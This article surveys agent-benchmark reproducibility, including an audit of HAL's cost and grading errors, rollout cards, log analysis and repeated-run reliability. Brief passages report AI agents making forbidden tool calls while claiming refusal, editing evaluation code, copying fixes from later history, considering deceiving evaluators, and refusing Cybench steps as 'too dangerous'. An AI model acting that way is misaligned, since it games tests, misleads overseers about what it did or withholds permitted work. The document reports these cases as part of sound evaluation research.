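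Of the 134 runs with logs that Liu checked, HAL listed 70 at exactly double the correct cost and 46 at the correct cost. Which runs were affected depended on the scaffold and the model's provider. For example, HAL lists $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort with Tool Calling on TAU-bench Airline, but the run cost $74.99. HAL lists the same model and scaffold without the extra reasoning at $69.78, so high effort seems to more than double the cost. If the $69.78 figure is correct, the real difference was about $5.

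HAL doubled some costs but not others, which can wrongly push an agent off the cost-accuracy frontier. Doubling every cost would have left the same agents on it. On SciCode, HAL lists the correct cost for all ten runs of one scaffold, but about twice the correct cost for most runs of the other two. Very large cost differences would remain after correcting the error. For example, HAL lists o3 with SciCode's tool-calling scaffold at $111.11 and o4-mini with the zero-shot scaffold at $1.74, both with 9.2% accuracy. Even if halved, the o3 cost would be about 32 times the o4-mini cost.

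Kapoor and colleagues had removed duplicate calls from the logs before analyzing the agents' behavior, but the code that calculated costs did not remove them.

### Rollouts that nobody graded

HAL's general scaffold ranked poorly on TAU-bench Airline largely because the grader often didn't run. TAU-bench grades a rollout only when the conversation formally ends, which happens if the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The general scaffold sends one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply to that message with the marker, so the conversation never formally ends and HAL records a score of zero.

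As a result, the grader ran on 98% of the rollouts with Tool Calling but only 51% of those with the general scaffold. Liu graded the rest offline by replaying the agent's tool calls on the airline database and applying TAU-bench's rule, which compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces. Liu used the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across all runs of the general scaffold, accuracy on these tasks rose from 30% to 43%. For the nine models run with both scaffolds, Tool Calling's 13-point lead became a tie.

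| Model | Tool Calling | General scaffold, as published | General scaffold, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

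The general scaffold ties only on average. It trails for seven of the nine models, in most cases by three points or less, and leads by 10 or 11 points for the other two. Each of its scores comes from only 40 to 82 rollouts, so the small gaps mean little.

Most of the gain comes from tasks that require no change to the database. On these tasks, TAU-bench passes any rollout that leaves the database as it was, even if the agent did nothing useful. The same rule applied to Tool Calling, so the comparison between the scaffolds is fair, but the rise to 43% overstates how many more tasks the agents solved. On tasks that do require a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. This smaller rise is better evidence of ability because the agent made the required change itself in each of the 23 newly passed rollouts.

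The replay gave the same score as HAL's grader for 97% of the graded Tool Calling rollouts and 84% of the general scaffold's. Almost all of the general scaffold's mismatches were rollouts that passed HAL's grader but failed in the replay, so the replay probably understates the general scaffold's score, if anything.

The correction removes the support that TAU-bench seemed to add to the 2025 study's finding that specialized scaffolds usually beat the general one. It does not overturn that finding, because the study's comparison used other benchmarks.

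### The grader's actions in the agent's log

TAU-bench's grader produces the correct final database by carrying out the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds every action to one list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete reference solution.

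Anyone who counts actions in these records, or trains a model on them, includes some actions that came from the grader. Cutting off the end of each record doesn't remove all of the grader's actions, because when the general scaffold hands a customer to a human, the grader runs before the scaffold's closing message and its actions end up in the middle. Liu's first report missed 73 such cases and needed a correction.

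These errors also show a limit of reproducibility. Other researchers could have rerun HAL's code on the same logs and obtained the same doubled costs and missing grades. The open logs made it possible to find the errors, but someone still had to recalculate the results in a different way.

### Old logs, new graders

The audit also covers τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench with its own leaderboard. The τ²-bench developers provide a command that rescores old logs with newer grading code, so that old and new results remain comparable. Liu tested the command on three sets of tasks.

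The developers had announced that banking scores would change. The new code moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth and reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 entries. The developers had also listed changes to the scoring criteria for airline tasks, but had not warned that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Those changes altered 77 of 800 results, raising some and lowering others, and swapped the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

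The telecom tasks produced the worst failure. Some agents had run in a "solo" mode, without a simulated customer. The command detects this mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four files contained a slightly different name. It therefore rebuilt the wrong environment, without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command printed warnings but no error, and returned scores that were 59 to 82 points too low, including one that fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

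### The response and the proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a member of HAL's team replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices, dated October 5, to the leaderboard. The notices cover the double counting. According to them, the general scaffold's TAU-bench scores are lower bounds, and users should remove the reference actions before studying an agent's behavior. As of November 3, the team had not recalculated the costs or scores or changed the published logs. The developers of τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's report, and an outside contributor's fix for the solo-mode fault was still waiting for approval.

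For future leaderboards, Liu proposes checks that use information the evaluation code already has:

- Publish the graded fraction, the share of rollouts that reached the grader. An entry reading "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have warned readers not to trust the comparison.
- Calculate costs from top-level log entries only, and show how the sum over all entries compares. A ratio of exactly two would point to double counting.
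- Label every logged action with its author: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
- Name the version of the grader and task data behind each score. After any rescoring, publish the changes task by task, and stop the rescoring if too many replayed calls fail.

Liu also wants each log archive to include a list of known errors, since people who have already downloaded the files will not see a notice on a website.

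The checks take little effort, but they target errors Liu had already found and would not have exposed the leaked examples or the poor fit between Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent. Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because many of them also use nested logging, grade only at the end of a conversation and change their graders over time. This is plausible, but the audit examined only two leaderboards.

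### HAL's current status

In their paper, Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain HAL for two years, adding new benchmarks, newer models and stronger scaffolds. They have since paused adding new models and turned to measuring agents' reliability. In July 2026, nine months after first publishing the paper, they archived the code repository. The leaderboard remains online, and its front page still lists the original TAU-bench scores and costs.

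## What else is being standardized besides the harness?

The Princeton group ran all its agents on one harness, but it used most benchmarks' tasks and answer keys unchanged and could afford only one run of most agents. Other researchers have since worked on tasks, graders and the records behind a score, while the group has turned to repeated runs. Newer shared harnesses also do some things that HAL's did not.

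### Tasks and graders

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is a set of guidelines for building agent benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues compiled it in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) from their own experience, previously reported faults and a survey of good practice. It covers faults in how a benchmark sets up tasks and scores outcomes. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has too few tests to catch every wrong repair. TAU-bench counts empty responses as successes, a flaw that also inflated some scores in Liu's audit.

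Zhu and colleagues found that such faults can cause performance to be overstated or understated by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 20% could be reported as anything from 0% to 40%. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark with an unusually complex grader, it reduced the overestimation by 33%.

Scores are still reproducible despite faults like these, since anyone who reruns the benchmark gets the same wrong number. But once the faults are fixed, new scores can't be compared with old ones, as happened with the banking tasks of τ²-bench. A checklist is therefore most useful before a benchmark is released, when there are no old scores to compare with.

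Some faults will get past any such check. *Continuous Benchmarks*, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks, describes a median task in version 3.0 of the benchmark as having 20 files and 4,000 lines of code. It says that nobody can now look at a frontier benchmark and tell at once whether it is correct, and that huge portions of the tasks in popular agent benchmarks are broken in subtle ways. If so, benchmarks will need repairs for as long as people use them, and a score will mean little unless it is reported with the version of the tasks and grader that produced it.

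The checklist cannot settle whether a benchmark should use deterministic graders, which always give the same verdict on the same result. WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's audited release of the original WebArena tasks, uses them. But such a grader can reject a correct answer that its developer did not foresee, as CORE-Bench's did over the last decimal place of an answer.

*WebArena-Pro* combines deterministic grading with grading by a model. Each of its 300 tasks has a list of criteria, and an agent must meet all of them. In one task, the agent has to read a chat history and create a file stating that a client meeting has moved to next Thursday. If a criterion has one unambiguous answer, such as an exact name, only a deterministic grader checks it. Otherwise, the benchmark tries a deterministic grader, then one that matches patterns in the agent's actions and the addresses it visited, and finally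 a model that reads the log. The criterion passes as soon as one grader accepts it.

This order lets correct but unexpected solutions pass. It also gives a wrong solution up to three chances to pass, and the last grader is a model, which may grade the same log differently if run again. WebArena-Pro does remove one cause of irreproducible results by resetting every website to its starting state before each task, which the original WebArena did not do.

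### Inspect and Harbor

Two harnesses now support far more benchmarks than HAL's nine. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, comes with a shared collection of ready-made benchmarks and stores every log in one format. Harbor is the Terminal-Bench team's rebuilt version of its own harness. According to the team's announcement, it can run containers in the cloud and works with any agent that can run in a container (Terminal-Bench, 2025). *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes conversions of more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor's format.

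In Harbor, a rollout is called a "trial" and a collection of trials a "job." According to Harbor's documentation, one job can combine several agents, models and benchmarks. The agents can be finished products such as Claude Code or Codex. This makes it easier than with HAL to test a model in the scaffold its customers use, which would have helped when evaluating Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

Even with a shared harness, the quality of the grader depends on the user. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, published *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide that builds an example in Harbor. A Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (Park, 2026), goes through the steps. In the example, a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyze Raman spectra of graphene, which are measurements of the light it scatters. The agent should fit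 a curve to each peak and then calculate a ratio that indicates defects in the material.

Before judging any model, the guide tests the evaluation itself with a script that skips the fitting and reads off the height of each peak. The script gets the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would give it full marks. The guide then adds a check on the fitted values. Harbor would run either version of the grader without raising an error.

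Users also still choose the scaffold, which can greatly affect accuracy. Park cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which replacing Codex with the simpler Terminus-2 lowered the accuracy of OpenAI models by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the auditors allowed more time per task, so they attributed it more to the time limit than to ability. Two laboratories could use the same harness, model and scaffold and still get different results because one set a shorter limit.

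Scores also depend on the machines used to run the evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared setups with more and fewer computing resources on coding benchmarks, and found that the setup alone could change scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leaders.

Evaluators can also standardize the infrastructure by running everything on the same servers. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes doing this with six open models on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a private benchmark from Google. Each task is a container holding a whole project, and grading may need another container and a model as judge. An evaluator usually needs a workstation, several access keys and a laptop that stays awake for a day. Rogge instead ran everything on Hugging Face's servers and published the code, which makes the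 run easier for others to repeat. However, the scaffolds were not built for this benchmark, so it remains unclear how well they suit it.

A companion tool, harbor-hf, is stricter about versions. It won't start a run until the user has listed the exact version of the code, the model and the benchmark, and a digital fingerprint of every container image and task. An evaluator who pins an open model this way doesn't have to worry that a provider will replace it under the same name, as Together AI did with DeepSeek R1. With closed models, evaluators still have to trust the provider not to do this.

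Even correctly counted costs depend on details outside the harness. Terminal-Bench calculated costs for Harbor-Index, a selection of hard tasks from many benchmarks, and found that open models cost far more with Claude Code than with Terminus-2. When Claude Code reached those models through OpenRouter, the provider could rarely reuse text it had already processed, so the runs mostly missed the discount for reused text. The added cost pushed the models off the cost-accuracy frontier. Someone reading a chart of cost against accuracy could easily attribute that cost to the models rather than to how they were accessed.

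### The record behind a score

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) shows that published comparisons of agents are affected by whether evaluators count tasks with no submission as failures or leave them out. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o submitted no repair for 50 of 500 tasks with the scaffold SWE-agent, but for only four with another scaffold, Agentless. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures and by 13.3 if those tasks are left out.

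Readers can seldom tell which rule a team used for failed rollouts. Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents and models. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts next to the main score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries the code dropped failures without showing a count, in 11 it included them in the score, and in 9 it logged them somewhere else. Inspect does better than many because it shows errors for individual samples by default.

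Their proposed remedy, the rollout card, is a package that researchers publish with a score. It contains:

- the rollout record, with the task, the state of the environment, every action and its result, the files produced, the timing, and any failure or cancellation;
- the reporting rules, meaning the procedures that turned the records into scores, with their versions where available;
- a "drops manifest" for each score, which lists what the rule read and what it left out;
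- any limits on release, such as passages removed for privacy.

The record must be readable without the software that produced it. Such a card would have made two of HAL's errors easier to spot, because it records each rollout's status and who performed each action.

Masters and colleagues rescored published results under different reporting rules, without running any agents, to see how much the rule matters.

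| Benchmark | What changed | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code that runs the tests or extracts the answer | 0.6 |
| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed matching rules or a model as judge | 4.2 |
| TAU-bench | Grading by the final database or by the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | Passing above the median or only with a gold medal | 20.9 |

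On TAU-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though each model's actions were the same under both graders.

Pass rates on MLE-Bench should differ between the two criteria, because a gold medal is harder to win than a place above the median. A grader that compares tool calls can also fail an agent that reached the right result another way. These figures show that the definition of "solved" can vary much more for agent tasks than for HumanEval, where the output is a short program. They do not mean that TAU-bench scores are uncertain by 17 points.

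Researchers can also use old records to answer new questions. Masters and colleagues did this without new rollouts, using the released labels from GAP, a safety benchmark, which cover both what agents wrote and what they did. Of 4,855 responses that were safe as text, 1,002 came with a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent visibly refused the request but made the call anyway.

Rollout cards do not stop a team from choosing the metric that makes its results look best, as their inventors concede. Publishing a record also does not mean that anyone will read it. HAL's logs were public for months before Liu found the doubled costs in them.

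### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark result is not credible until someone has analyzed the logs. People usually infer three things from a score: that the agent has the ability the benchmark tests, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong without the score showing it. A coding agent may have copied the repair from the project's later history. A correct repair may still be too poor for the project to accept, and one study found this was true of half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench. A failing score also doesn't show whether the failure was harmless or harmful, like the wrong charges in HAL's airline runs.

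The Raman example is a simple case of the first problem. The open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 rollouts, and by the score alone it seemed bad at fitting curves. According to Park, the logs showed that it had produced no results file in 11 of the 13 and a wrong fit in only two. A developer would fix a missing file and a wrong fit in quite different ways.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis. The first is that better benchmarks would suffice. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, and that agents have already edited evaluation code in ways nobody expected. The second is that only outcomes matter. They reply that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly has the same outcome as one that never considers it, but the two don't deserve the same trust. The third is that log analysis is unreliable. They concede that its methods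 are imperfect but argue that it provides information that outcomes cannot, at a much lower cost than more runs.

A log search that misses most cases may leave evaluators more confident than they should be. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe running Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security challenges, in Inspect. The scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the logs, they saw agents decline key steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. They then searched all the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous," but found only a few refusals, because models refuse in many different ways. Someone who had started with the word search might have concluded that refusals were rare.

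Their guide therefore recommends first reading logs by hand, including those of failures, suspiciously short successes and runs that hit a limit. Kirgis and colleagues add that the purpose should determine the method. If an evaluator is looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, the search should be as broad as possible, since false alarms are easy to rule out by hand.

This practice is in some tension with rollout cards. In the Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. That is reasonable for studying refusals, but it discards evidence of crashes and timeouts. With a drops manifest, later readers would at least know that runs had been removed.

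### Solving a task once and solving it every time

No standard for tasks or logs removes the variation between one run and the next. To measure it, evaluators run each task k times and report two figures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. If an agent has probability p of solving a task and the tries are independent, the chances for that task are

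at least once: 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

every time: p<sup>k</sup>

Two imaginary agents with the same accuracy show the difference:

| Agent | Accuracy | At least once in 5 | All 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves half of the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic: has an even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |

A single run cannot distinguish a consistent agent from an erratic one. The erratic agent may be better for a programmer who checks each attempt, since it will solve almost anything in a few tries, but an airline could not trust it with bookings.

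Real agents are somewhere in between. After pausing HAL's original leaderboard, the Princeton group measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). According to the accompanying web page, *Key Findings*, every model had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents also handled technical faults well but harmless rewording of their instructions poorly, so two evaluators who phrase a task differently may get different scores.

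The group recommends repeated runs of the same task and runs with varied wording and faults. It also recommends new evaluations at regular intervals, which give evaluators a way to notice when a provider has changed a model without announcing it.

Repeated runs do not deal with every kind of chance, however. The standard error of about 7 points for 50 tasks at 50% accuracy concerns how well the score would generalize to new tasks of the same kind. The error from rerunning the same n tasks depends on the agent's chance p<sub>i</sub> on each one:

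√(Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)) / n

This is zero for the steady agent, because it gets the same score every time, and again about 7 points for the erratic agent. Independent reruns can therefore contribute at most about 7 points at this accuracy and number of tasks, and a real agent will usually vary less.

This distinction determines whether an evaluator should add runs or tasks. Averaging five runs cuts the erratic agent's rerun error from 7 points to about 3. For the steady agent, only more tasks would reduce the uncertainty about its score on 50 new tasks. On WebArena-Pro, the two leading agents both scored 62.3% and the next scored 60.7%, a difference of five tasks out of 300. The standard error of each score for new tasks is nearly 3 points, so the benchmark gives little reason to expect the leaders to stay ahead on other websites.

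Running a task repeatedly cannot reveal that its answer key is wrong. A capable agent will fail such a task in every run, just as it would if it lacked the ability. When Rabanser and colleagues removed tasks with grading errors, the agents' measured safety and predictability improved in almost every case.
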